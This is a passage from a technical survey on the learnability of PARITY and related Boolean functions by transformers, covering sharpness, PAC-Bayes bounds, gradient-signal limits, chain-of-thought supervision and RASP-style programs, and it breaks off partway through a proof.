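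Plain gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η, which supports one version of the premise. Suppose the loss near a minimum is λw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is greater than 2/η, each step ends further from the minimum than the last. Hahn and Rofin cite a 2023 paper by Damian and colleagues on how gradient descent at this limit moves back towards flatter regions.

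The theorem implies that the curvature around any PARITY solution it covers grows without bound as strings get longer. Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η can settle only at minima whose curvature is below 2/η, so it should be unable to settle at PARITY beyond some length. It can settle at any minimum below this limit, not only the flattest. The experiments used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the 2/η limit does not apply to them directly.

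There is experimental evidence too. Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent tends to reach flatter minima with small batches. In the 25-bit PARITY runs, sharpness fell after the network had fitted the data.

The same runs also count against a strong version of the premise. At 25 bits, sharpness did not stop the optimizer from moving into a sharp minimum, because that solution had a much lower loss. Sharpness also ended higher with weight decay than without it, because weight decay made the weights smaller and the blowup grew to compensate. The preference for small weights built into many training recipes can therefore work against a preference for flat minima.

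Sharpness during training depends only on the training strings, rather than on all possible strings. Hahn and Rofin argue that this makes little difference, because a random sample of strings has the same sharpness on average, even if no two strings in it are one flip apart. A transformer at a flat minimum of the training loss should then have limited sensitivity across all strings. This argument is exact for weights chosen before the sample is drawn, but training fits the weights to the sample. In the 10-bit experiment, sharpness on the training strings was almost the same as on all 1,024, which is somewhat reassuring.

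Transformers may also learn functions of low sensitivity because sensitive functions occupy little volume in weight space, which Hahn and Rofin point out is implied by their own proof. This explanation competes with the one based on flatness, but the two are related because a flat minimum is surrounded by weights that work almost as well, and none of these experiments separates them.

Researchers often make the different claim that flat minima generalize better. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) and concluded that sharpness is not a good indicator of generalization in modern networks. This held even for definitions of sharpness that stay the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function. Within groups of similar models, sharpness and generalization were much less correlated for vision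 transformers than in the restricted settings where the correlation had been strong.

This finding does not contradict Hahn and Rofin, who cite it. Their argument requires that training prefers flat minima and that flat minima have low sensitivity, but not that low sensitivity is the right choice. If the true function is PARITY, a preference for flat minima leads to the wrong answer.

### A guarantee for low-degree functions

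The sharpness theorem shows that highly sensitive functions must have sharp minima. It leaves open whether low-degree functions have flat ones, and whether a flat solution that fits the training data is correct on new strings. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) addresses both questions by building a fairly flat transformer by hand and applying PAC-Bayes theory to it.

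A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over weights, a prior and a posterior. We fix the prior before seeing any data, and here it is a normal distribution centred at zero with standard deviation σ. The posterior may depend on the data, and here it is the same distribution centred at the learned weights. The bound limits the average loss on new data, for weights drawn from the posterior, to the average training loss for those weights plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between the two distributions and shrinks with the number of training examples.

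Increasing the noise scale σ makes the two distributions overlap more, which lowers the penalty, but it also raises the training loss, and does so faster at a sharp minimum. The bound is therefore lowest for networks that have small weights and tolerate a lot of noise. It holds for every posterior at once, so it remains valid when the weights depend on the training sample.

Lintilhac and Shaikh consider functions that are sums of w parities, each over d bits, with positive coefficients and w no larger than the string length n. Their transformer has two attention layers with one feed-forward network between them, and no layer normalization. It works as follows:

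1. Each of the first w positions is responsible for one parity. It attends almost equally to the d bits of that parity, using scores of 2 log n, and so obtains the share of ones among them.
2. The feed-forward network turns this share into the parity. It has 4(d + 1) hidden units, which together produce a wave that alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of ones increases.
3. The second attention layer adds up the w results with the right coefficients.

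Flipping one bit changes the share of ones by only 1/d, but the wave must move all the way from 0 to 1 or back. A larger d therefore requires a steeper wave, and the output weights that produce it have size 4d. There are about 4d of these weights, so the sum of their squares is of order d³. With w parities to compute, the trace of the Hessian is of order wd³, which is the main result. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights, so it measures sharpness for very small noise.

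For a learned network that is at least as flat and has weights at least as small overall as this construction, the full bound is

loss on new strings ≤ σ² (G + P/2) + 2 √( (v²/2m) · ( N/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ) ) )

- G is half the bound on the Hessian trace, 4 + 4w(2 + d + 32d² + 32d³).
- P allows for the curvature being larger at the noisy weights than at the original ones.
- N bounds the sum of the squared weights, and is of order d³ + wd · (log n)².
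- v describes how much the loss varies from string to string.
- m is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The loss on the left is that of the learned network with noise added to its weights, not that of the network itself.

Lintilhac and Shaikh trained two-layer transformers on random functions of 20-bit strings, with 8,192 examples. They used 11 functions for each combination of degree (1 to 5) and number of terms (1, 7, 14 or 20). The gap between training and test loss rose faster than linearly with degree, and faster still for functions with more terms. This agrees with the form of the bound. Training did not converge on some degree-5 functions, which they replaced with new ones, so the degree-5 results may come from easier functions.

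### How many examples the bound needs

The size of the guarantee depends heavily on P. Lintilhac and Shaikh can bound P by calculation alone, but the result is extremely large, so they also give a partly empirical version in which they measure P by adding noise to the hand-built network.

Their worked example is a sum of ten two-bit parities that together cover 20 bits, so d = 2 and w = 10. They report that the part-empirical bound is informative at 8,192 examples, whereas the fully analytic bound needs about 2 billion. The fully analytic bound is not useful here because only 2²⁰ (about 1 million) 20-bit strings exist. A learner with 2 billion random examples would have seen practically every string many times and could look up the answers.

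The claim about 8,192 examples also appears too strong. For this function, G is 15,524 and N is about 1,304, and the calculation uses v = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 1 million examples and the best choice of σ, the formula gives 0.239 without P, and 0.327 when Lintilhac and Shaikh include the measured P. With 8,192 examples, it gives about 1.19 even without P. The experiments scale the target functions to a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would have a loss of 1, and a bound of 1.19 is uninformative. The formula falls below 1 only at about 14,000 examples.

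Even the guarantee of 0.327 is only slightly better than what memorization would achieve. One million random draws would include about 61 percent of all 20-bit strings, so a learner that memorized these and guessed the average on the rest would have a loss of about 0.39 under the same scaling.

The result also depends on v. Lintilhac and Shaikh estimated it from the losses of trained networks on validation strings, found values between 0.01 and 0.1, and used the lowest. With v = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.1 at 1 million examples, so the bound would no longer be informative. Estimating v this way also makes the guarantee depend on how the network behaves on new strings, which is what the guarantee is supposed to predict.

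For comparison, a bound by Edelman and colleagues that uses only the size of the weights gives 1.01 at 1 million examples. Using sharpness therefore improves the guarantee in this case. The advantage eventually disappears as the number of examples m grows, because the older bound shrinks like m^(−1/2) and the new one like m^(−1/3).

### Whether training finds something as flat as the construction

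The bound applies to a trained network only if training finds weights that fit the data and are no larger and no sharper than those of the construction. Lintilhac and Shaikh imagine a learner that minimizes the training loss plus penalties on weight size and sharpness, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee the requirement is met. If the construction has size 10 and sharpness 10, minimizing the sum would favor a solution with size 15 and sharpness 1, even though its weights are larger. They therefore state the requirement as an assumption and give theoretical and experimental reasons for it.

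The better theoretical argument is that the construction is larger and sharper than it needs to be. If we multiply the first set of feed-forward weights by a positive number and divide the second set by the same number, a ReLU network computes the same function. In the construction, the second set contributes more than the first to both size and sharpness, so rebalancing the two sets reduces both quantities. Weights that meet the requirement therefore exist.

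Lintilhac and Shaikh also argue that a learner could drop the hidden units needed only for rare strings, such as the string of all zeros. This argument is less convincing at low degree, because the hidden units respond to the number of ones among d bits. Those bits are all zero in one out of 2ᵈ strings, which is a quarter of the training data when d = 2.

The experimental evidence is stronger. For the same functions, the trained networks had weights and Hessian traces roughly 100 times smaller than the construction's. However, the theorem requires low average sharpness after adding noise, while the comparison uses sharpness at the learned weights. The theorem also assumes zero training loss, while the experiments stopped at a loss below 0.02.

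If trained networks are so much flatter than the construction, they probably compute the function in another way. Lintilhac and Shaikh examined very small trained transformers and found one whose attention picked out the bits of individual parities and whose feed-forward network produced a wave, as in the construction. They emphasize that such close matches are rare. The guarantee holds without a match, but the factor of d³ comes from this particular wave. If trained networks use a different mechanism, their sharpness may grow with the degree at a different rate. At degree 5, the sharpness of the trained networks rose less steeply than expected, which hints at this.

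The guarantee is also only an upper bound, so its growth with degree does not prove that the error grows with degree. It covers only functions with at most n terms, which excludes MAJORITY, whose expansion has 2ⁿ⁻¹. Yet transformers learn MAJORITY easily, and its measured sharpness is low. Average sensitivity describes this case better than degree and the number of terms do.

Finally, the bound applies to a network that already fits the training data, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent can reach a flat solution, even if one exists. Lintilhac and Shaikh could get networks to converge only up to degree 5, and the degree-5 runs took many times longer than those at lower degrees.

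## What gradient descent can learn, with and without intermediate steps

Gradient descent can only find a function if the gradients contain information about it. For a parity over k hidden bits, the gradients contain very little at first, and theorists have used this to derive lower bounds on training time that do not depend on the architecture. Writing out intermediate results makes the same parities easy to learn.

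### Weak gradients for hidden parities

Suppose the label y is the product of three bits out of 50, where each bit is 1 or −1, and the learner does not know which three. There are 50 · 49 · 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets. If the learner guesses a set and compares its product with the labels, a partly correct guess matches no better than an entirely wrong one. For example, if the target is x₁x₂x₃, then x₁x₂x₄ agrees with it on exactly half of all strings, and so does the product of three irrelevant bits.

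This also limits the gradient. For a network f with squared loss, the gradient with respect to a weight w is

2 · mean of (f · ∂f/∂w) − 2 · mean of (y · ∂f/∂w)

Only the second mean depends on the target, and it equals the Fourier-Walsh coefficient of ∂f/∂w on the hidden set. A function's squared coefficients add up to its mean square. If ∂f/∂w has mean square 1, its squared coefficients on the 19,600 candidate sets therefore average at most 1/19,600, so a typical coefficient is at most 1/140. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a more general bound by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which says that the variance of the gradient across the candidate targets is at most of the order of its squared size divided by the number of candidates.

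A gradient averaged over B random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√B, so detecting a signal of 1/140 takes on the order of 19,600 examples. If rounding or noise exceeds the signal, the network receives nearly the same update whichever three bits are relevant.

| Hidden set | Candidates | Typical correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | 1/140 |
| 4 of 40 bits | 91,390 | 1/302 |
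| 5 of 100 bits | about 75 million | 1/8,677 |
| 25 of 50 bits | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1/11,000,000 |
| All 40 of 40 bits | 1 | no limit |

For a fixed k, the number of candidates grows like nᵏ. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that, as a result, gradient descent on any architecture with a constant level of noise needs a number of computational steps that grows at least like n to a power proportional to k. The counts also fit an earlier result from Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose transformers learned parities of 4 bits among 40 but did poorly on 5 among 100, where there are about 800 times as many candidates.

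Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 20 examples identify the right three bits out of 50 about 98 percent of the time. A lack of data therefore does not explain the difficulty. If the labels have no errors, Gaussian elimination finds the set in polynomial time by combining individual examples, whereas a gradient averages over them. Kim and Suzuki point out that a network trained with stochastic gradient descent could in principle carry out such an algorithm, as Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020. The lower bound therefore applies to learners that receive only noisy, averaged gradients.

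### Hidden progress during training

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks come close to this limit on small problems. They trained 15 network configurations on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits among n = 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every setting, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of the learning rates. Transformers trained with the Adam optimizer also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, but the exponent increased on larger problems.

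In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Three results suggest that the network was not finding the right set by luck, although the sudden rise looks like random search. Random search is most likely to succeed on its first guess, but Barak and colleagues saw no very early finishes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they used different examples. Widening the network eventually stopped helping, although more neurons should speed up a search made of independent guesses.

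A calculation for a single neuron shows where the information comes from. Let the neuron compute ReLU(w · x) with every weight equal to 1, and let training increase its correlation with the label. The gradient for weight i then has the size of

mean of y · xᵢ · [sum of the bits ≥ 0]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If bit i belongs to the hidden set, it cancels from y and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If not, y · xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The bracket is MAJORITY, shifted and halved, and MAJORITY has larger coefficients on smaller products. For k = 4 and n = 51, the gradient is about 0.00115 on each of the four relevant weights and 0.00007 on each of the others.

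The difference shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so a single gradient computed on a batch of order n^(k−1) examples is enough to identify the hidden set. Barak and colleagues extend this to prove that two-layer ReLU networks learn sparse parities. The proof requires even k, starting weights of ±1 and batches of order nᵏ, so it does not explain why training also worked with batches of a single example.

To explain the plateau, they analyse a network that divides the bits into k groups and multiplies k linear functions, one per group. Each group contains one relevant bit. With a loss that rewards correlation with the label, only the relevant weights have a non-zero gradient on average, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3 and starting weights of 1, this gives dw/dt = w², so

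w = 1 / (1 − t)

The irrelevant weights stay at 1. In a group of 101 bits, the 100 irrelevant bits add up to a random number of typical size 10, which hides the relevant bit until its weight w is also about 10.

| Share of training time | Relevant weight w | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 49.8% |
| 90% | 10 | about 34% |
| 95% | 20 | about 7% |

The weight grows throughout, but the error rate hardly changes during the first half. Barak and colleagues prove that when k is at least 3, the share of training time spent at an error of 49 percent or more approaches 1 as the strings get longer. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training also rose steadily while the loss was still flat.

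### Full PARITY is a different problem

The counting argument does not apply to PARITY of all n bits, because there is only one such function. An algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs PARITY would succeed. The difficulty must therefore come from the particular network and its starting weights.

A symmetry argument is also available for sparse parities. If the starting weights treat all positions alike, the parity of the first three bits is as hard to learn as the parity of any other three, so the average difficulty over all such parities applies to each one. This argument doesn't help with full PARITY, because reordering the positions leaves it unchanged and gives no other candidates to average over. The known hardness results require both k and n − k to grow with n, which excludes full PARITY, where k = n.

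In the single-neuron calculation, changing the scale or pattern of the starting weights can remove the gradient signal for the same function. For full PARITY, the gradient on weight i is the coefficient of the bracket on the other n − 1 bits. With equal weights, this gradient is about 0.0025 for 30 bits and shrinks only like n^(−3/2) for even n. For 31 bits it is exactly zero, because MAJORITY's even-degree coefficients are all zero. The gradient is also zero if one starting weight exceeds the sum of all the others, since the bracket then depends on a single bit.

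Architecture also matters. In experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, LSTMs easily learned 40-bit PARITY, but transformers did not. The sharpness theorems provide a possible explanation that is specific to transformers and does not involve a search among candidates.

### Staircases and the limits of degree

Degree alone doesn't determine how hard a function is for gradient descent either. Compare two functions of degree 3:

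x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The second has what theorists call the staircase property, because each product adds one bit to the product before it. To see the effect, take a neuron σ(w · x) with small weights and write the slope of its activation function as

σ′(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + …

For the parity x₁x₂x₃, the leading part of the gradient on w₁ has size 2a₂w₂w₃. If the starting weights are about 1/√n, this is of order 1/n. For a parity of k bits, the leading part is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), which matches the signal Barak and colleagues found.

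For the staircase, the term x₁ gives w₁ a gradient of size a₀, which does not shrink with n. After w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient of about a₁w₁. After w₂ has grown too, the last term gives w₃ a gradient of about 2a₂w₁w₂. Each signal is large by the time the network needs it, provided that a₀, a₁ and a₂ are not zero. (A network needs several neurons to output the target, but this is how it can find the relevant bits.)

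Average sensitivity does not capture the contrast between staircases and parities. A staircase with k terms, scaled to a mean square of 1, has average sensitivity (k + 1)/2, and a parity of k bits has average sensitivity k. These values are of the same order, but only the parity's gradient signal shrinks with n.

### Trained and fixed attention

Attention is the natural place for a transformer to select the k relevant bits. *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) compares a transformer with trained attention to one with fixed attention.

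The first has k heads and a fixed feed-forward network that already computes parity from the average of k bits. The positional encodings place the n positions around a circle, so each head needs only two numbers to attend to any position. The paper proves that gradient descent trains the heads to attend to the relevant bits, using a number of parameters proportional to k. A feed-forward network alone needs at least on the order of n parameters, because it must start with a connection to every bit that might be relevant.

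"Efficiently" here refers to parameters, not training time. The proof uses exact gradients over all 2ⁿ strings, and its guaranteed rate of decrease in the loss contains a factor of 2^(−(n+1)). For 50 bits, the guarantee may therefore require more than 10¹⁵ steps. The proof also uses an inequality that Han and Ghoshdastidar state for all settings of the heads, but it cannot hold for all of them. Heads that start identical receive identical updates, so they can never spread out over k distant bits. Random starting angles avoid exact ties, but the inequality does not rely on that randomness.

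The second theorem concerns fixed attention with a trainable feed-forward network. If there are few heads, some position receives little attention from all of them on most strings. Flipping its bit barely changes the input to the feed-forward network, although it reverses the parity of every set that contains the position. The loss for such a set stays near chance unless

(number of heads)² × (product of the feed-forward weight norms)

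grows at least in proportion to n. This shows that fixed attention fails on long enough strings, but the bound is weak at ordinary lengths. For k = 3, the fixed feed-forward network from the first theorem has a norm product of about 123. With three heads and norms of this size, the bound gives no information below about 5,500 bits.

Barak and colleagues prove a similar limit for narrow networks in which training adjusts only the weights in a sum of fixed features. A small set of features chosen in advance cannot fit all possible parities, so training has to change the features.

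### The globality degree

The results on parities rely on independent random bits. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, the globality degree, that applies to any task on sequences of tokens. It is the smallest number k for which some k input positions, together with the token histogram (how often each token occurs), carry information about the answer. This mutual information may shrink as the input length n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

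A parity of k bits, with k at most n/2, has globality degree k, because any k − 1 of its bits are independent of the answer and the histogram doesn't help predict it. MAJORITY has the lowest possible globality degree, 1, although its polynomial degree is n for odd n.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to do slightly better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays bounded as inputs grow. The conjecture covers polynomial-size transformers with random positional embeddings and bidirectional attention. They prove only that such learning fails when the degree is unbounded, and only for one task.

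That task is a variant of their cycle task, in which the input lists the edges of a graph in random order. The graph is either one cycle of 2n vertices or two cycles of n vertices, and the model must decide whether two marked vertices are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. In experiments with GPT-2-style models, the number of training steps needed rose roughly exponentially with n. A model with 10 million parameters failed for n ≥ 7, even after 100,000 steps.

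The theorem covers graphs with three marked vertices and either one cycle of length 3n or three cycles of length n. It assumes gradient descent on the full distribution, with polynomial limits on quantities such as the number of steps and the precision. The evidence for other tasks, and for the claim that low globality is sufficient, is experimental.

Globality degree concerns only the first improvement over chance. For full PARITY, the histogram alone determines the answer, so the conjecture predicts that transformers can efficiently learn to do slightly better than chance. This is consistent with their difficulty learning PARITY on long strings, because even MAJORITY agrees with PARITY on about 54 percent of 101-bit strings. The sum of x₁ and a parity of 20 other bits has globality degree 1, since x₁ alone is informative, but learning the rest is as hard as learning any hidden parity of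 20 bits. As a next step, Abbe and colleagues suggest a "globality leap" to cover later improvements.

### PARITY of 1011 in steps

Intermediate steps split a hard target into easier ones. To find the parity of 1011, a model can write the parity of the bits so far after each bit, with 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number:

| Step | Next bit | Previous result | New result | Same result as a product of ±1 bits |
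|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ = −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | x₁x₂ = −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x₁x₂x₃ = +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁x₂x₃x₄ = −1 |

The last result is 1, so 1011 has an odd number of ones. Each step combines only two symbols, the next bit and the previous result. The products in the last column are also the terms of a staircase. Training on the running results gives the network the staircase's lower-degree terms, which the parity of all four bits lacks.

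Abbe and colleagues show that these running products reduce the globality degree of a k-bit parity from k to 2. In their experiments, transformers then learned parities easily. Three other accounts explain the benefit through sensitivity, gradients and generalization bounds.

### Lower sensitivity at each step

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer simulating any such machine writes out the state after each symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded regardless of input length. For PARITY, the two states are odd and even, and each step has sensitivity 2 as a function of the bits and the earlier results. The final answer still depends on every bit, but the transformer never has to compute it in one pass.

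The main term of the sharpness bound is then of order 2/n, which tends to zero, so the theorem no longer implies that the minimum is sharp. Hahn and Rofin tested this on an encoder-decoder transformer that predicted the running parity at each step. Its sharpness stayed low and rose little up to lengths of around 300, whereas the sharpness of networks that computed PARITY in a single pass rose steadily between 4 and 30 bits.

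Hahn and Rofin argue that theories of expressivity cannot explain the benefit of intermediate steps. Those theories correctly predict that PARITY is easy with steps, but the ones that attribute more power to transformers also predict that it is easy without them. Hahn and Rofin's own result shows that the steps remove one obstacle to learning, but does not prove that training succeeds.

### Stronger gradients with supervised steps

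Kim and Suzuki prove results about training on the parity of k hidden bits among n, where k is a power of 2. They arrange the steps as a tree. For 1011, the first pair, 10, gives 1, the second pair, 11, gives 0, and combining these results gives 1. The tree has k − 1 results, including the final answer, on log₂ k levels.

Their transformer has one layer with one attention head, and its attention scores depend only on position. A fixed feed-forward function turns the average of two ±1 bits into their product by mapping 0 to −1 and both +1 and −1 to +1. Training therefore only has to find which two earlier positions each step should attend to.

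The first theorem covers training without supervised intermediate steps, when k grows in proportion to n and there are exponentially many candidate sets. If there are exponentially many examples, an adversary can add exponentially small errors to the gradients so that no method with a polynomial number of gradient queries does noticeably better than guessing.

The second theorem covers teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier results as input while it learns each new one. A single gradient update is then enough, with slightly more than n² examples and a suitably large learning rate. The proof works as follows:

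1. All attention weights start equal, so each predicted step begins with an average over all earlier positions.
2. The gradient contains the correlation of each true result with every product of two earlier symbols.
3. For the two symbols that determine the result, this correlation is exactly 1. For other pairs it is usually about 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of examples.
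4. With enough examples, the update therefore raises the scores of the right two positions well above all the others.

By the earlier count, a parity of 32 bits among 64 has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates. Supervising the intermediate steps replaces this search with 31 separate searches, each over at most 4,371 pairs.

The proven gap is much smaller for realistic amounts of data. With polynomially many examples, the lower bound is also polynomial. For instance, with n¹² examples it is only somewhat more than n^(1/4) gradient queries, compared with one query under teacher forcing.

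The third theorem removes teacher forcing, so the network must build on its own earlier results instead of correct ones. It then needs log₂ k updates, one for each level of the tree. Errors at one level corrupt the levels above, so Kim and Suzuki add a filter. The network also processes unlabeled random strings, and if its results at one level are nearly all −1, the filter blocks all higher levels until training has fixed that one. The loss still compares every intermediate result with the correct one.

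In experiments on 64-bit strings with 100,000 examples, Kim and Suzuki trained four versions. For a parity of 32 bits, they behaved as follows:

- **Final answer only:** the network generated the same chain of results, but the loss covered only the answer. It failed completely, and a multilayer transformer did no better.
- **Supervised steps alone:** the network improved on the intermediate results but became unstable, and its answers stayed at chance.
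- **Supervised steps with teacher forcing:** the network learned the parity.
- **Supervised steps with the filter:** the network learned the parity one level at a time.

Supervision of the steps was therefore necessary in this setting but not sufficient, since the network also needed protection from its own early errors.

### A smaller generalization bound

Lintilhac and Shaikh apply their PAC-Bayes bound to PARITY of all n bits. In the notation of the previous section, the bound on the error without steps is

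4 · exp( −m/(8v²) + mσ²(2G + P)/(4v²) + N/(2σ²) )

where G, P and N take their values for a single parity of n bits. With steps, these quantities take their values for a parity of two bits, and the bound gains a factor of n because any of the n steps might fail. Lintilhac and Shaikh conclude that the bound grows exponentially with length without steps and only linearly with them.

The difference comes from the steepness of the wave that turns a count into a parity. G is 1,556 for two bits and about 1.08 million for 20. Lintilhac and Shaikh also give a simpler version of the bound for learning without intermediate steps. For a 20-bit string, its exponent uses 20 times the two-bit values. That would make G about 31,000 instead of 1.08 million, so the simpler version understates the growth and doesn't follow from the original bound.

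With intermediate steps, N still grows like (log n)², and the analytic bound on P also grows with n. Both are in the exponent, so growth is linear only if we treat them as constant.

If we ignore P and choose σ well, the number of examples each bound requires grows like G times N, which is about n⁶ without intermediate steps and (log n)² with them. The guarantee is therefore weaker without steps, but the requirement is still polynomial, so the result doesn't show that learning without steps must fail.

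### The supervision each account assumes

| Account | Target | Without steps | With steps | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Rofin | full PARITY and other automata | sharp minima on long strings | bounded sensitivity at each step | none in the theorem; every running parity in the experiment |
| Kim and Suzuki | parity of k hidden bits | hard to learn from noisy gradients | one update, or log₂ k | every result in the tree, also given as input under teacher forcing |
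| Lintilhac and Shaikh | full PARITY | weak upper bound on error | much stronger upper bound | every running parity |

These accounts mostly complement each other. The gradient argument explains why a few hidden bits are hard to find, which the sharpness bound does not. The sharpness bound covers full PARITY, which depends on every bit and so has no hidden subset to find. Intermediate steps help in both cases because each step depends on only two symbols.

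In all the successful training methods, someone who already knows the algorithm has to supply the network with correct intermediate results. Abbe and colleagues call this an educated scratchpad. With an agnostic scratchpad, the model can write any intermediate steps and receives feedback only on the final answer. They conjecture that this does not help with tasks of high globality degree, and they prove it for the same variant of the cycle task. Consistent with the conjecture, Kim and Suzuki's network failed when it received feedback only on the answer. Both results concern training from scratch, so they do not directly cover reasoning language models, which are pretrained on large amounts of text.

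### Inductive scratchpads

A model trained with supervised intermediate steps can still fail on problems that need more steps than any in training. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs with 24 vertices, where the scratchpad followed the edges from one marked vertex for 6 steps. The model was perfect on the training distribution but failed on test graphs of the same size that required 12 steps.

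They trace the failure to the model attending to all its earlier steps, which ties what it learns to the number of steps it has seen. In their inductive scratchpad, each new state depends only on the original question and the latest state. They mask attention to older states and renumber the positions, so that every step looks like the first one. The model then learns a single rule for getting from one state to the next, and it solves the graphs that need 12 steps.

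For PARITY, Abbe and colleagues inserted random spaces between the bits and had the model track its position in the input along with the running parity. Models trained on up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. They compare this with a gain of about 10 bits in earlier work by Anil and colleagues. On addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18, and another generalized from 4 to 26 but needed a less natural input format.

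The improvement depends on a mask and a format designed for step-by-step problems, and on PARITY it still extends to less than twice the training length. A rule that uses only two symbols at each step is correct at every length, but the model must also find the right bit in longer and longer inputs.

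## Predicting generalization to longer inputs from short programs

Theories of expressivity that allow majority gates overpredict what transformers learn, because PARITY is easy to compute with those gates. Researchers have tried to fix this by replacing circuits with short programs, built from a smaller set of operations that resemble what attention does easily. Such a program works on inputs of any length, so if training on short inputs finds the corresponding weights, those weights should also work on long inputs.

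### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, started from RASP and removed operations they expected to be hard to learn. In the resulting language, RASP-L, all values are small integers and there are no loops. Programs can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as dividing a position by two.

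The conjecture concerns transformers that already do nearly perfectly on their training lengths. They are likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- a single transformer can represent the correct rule at all lengths;
- a short RASP-L program expresses the rule;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues tested four tasks for which they could write a short program and three for which they could not.

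| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training inputs | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | yes | 60 | near perfect up to 150 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | yes | 10 | median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copying distinct symbols | yes | 40 | perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | yes | 35 | strong at 50 |
| Copying strings of two repeated symbols | none found | various | failed |
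| Addition and PARITY | none found | various | chance level with 5 or more extra tokens |

The third condition matters too. When all the counting sequences in training had the same length, the transformer did not generalize to other lengths.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to change the tasks. For PARITY, they labelled every bit and had the model write the label of each 1, followed by the running parity. A short program can solve this version, and all models trained on up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate on 50. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, they tried intermediate steps that look natural to people but require a more complex program, and accuracy fell.

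Zhou and colleagues did not fully formalize RASP-L, so failing to find a program does not prove that none exists. They also acknowledge that finding the shortest program for a training set is probably intractable, and that the conjecture doesn't predict how far a model will generalize.

### Counting with C-RASP

Yang and Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, extended it to prove a version of the conjecture. A C-RASP program is a list of operations, each of which produces a count or a truth value at every position i. The main operation is

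C(i) := #[j ≤ i] P(j)

which counts the positions up to i where P is true. Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts, combine truth values with AND and NOT, and choose between two counts depending on a truth value. The last truth value at the last position is the answer.

MAJORITY takes three lines, where Q₁(j) means that position j holds a one and Q₀(j) that it holds a zero:

1. C₁(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q₁(j)
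2. C₀(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q₀(j)
3. M(i) := C₁(i) ≥ C₀(i)

On the string 01101, the program produces these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M | false | true | true | true | true |

A transformer can do both counts with the averaging head described earlier. At position i, this head averages over the start marker and the bits so far, which gives C₁/(i + 1) and C₀/(i + 1), or 3/6 and 2/6 at the end of the example. The fractions share a denominator, so the feed-forward network can compare them instead of the counts.

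For this comparison, Huang and colleagues use a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Near a tie, the fractions differ by only about 1/n, but the step function's output still changes fully at every length. Real transformers don't have step functions. ReLU units can approximate one as closely as desired, but the approximation has to get steeper as strings get longer.

A C-RASP program can also count the positions where a comparison holds. For example, a string of brackets is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. A program can count both kinds up to each position, then check that the totals are equal and that the number of positions where closing brackets are ahead is zero.

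Huang and colleagues add two kinds of positional operation. Local operations read a symbol at a fixed distance from position i, such as the one just before it. Periodic operations test properties such as whether i is even.

### Why PARITY has no C-RASP program

The proof by Huang and colleagues starts with strings that contain only ones, and with programs that have no positional operations:

1. An operation that reads only the current symbol gives the same result at every position.
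2. Suppose that, from some position onwards, the conditions inside all the counts stop changing. Each count then either grows by one at every position or stays fixed.
3. A comparison of such counts has the form a·i + b ≥ 0, with fixed a and b. It changes at most once as i grows, so it also settles on a permanent answer.
4. Repeating this for every level of nesting shows that the whole program eventually gives the same answer at all lengths. It cannot tell an even number of ones from an odd number.

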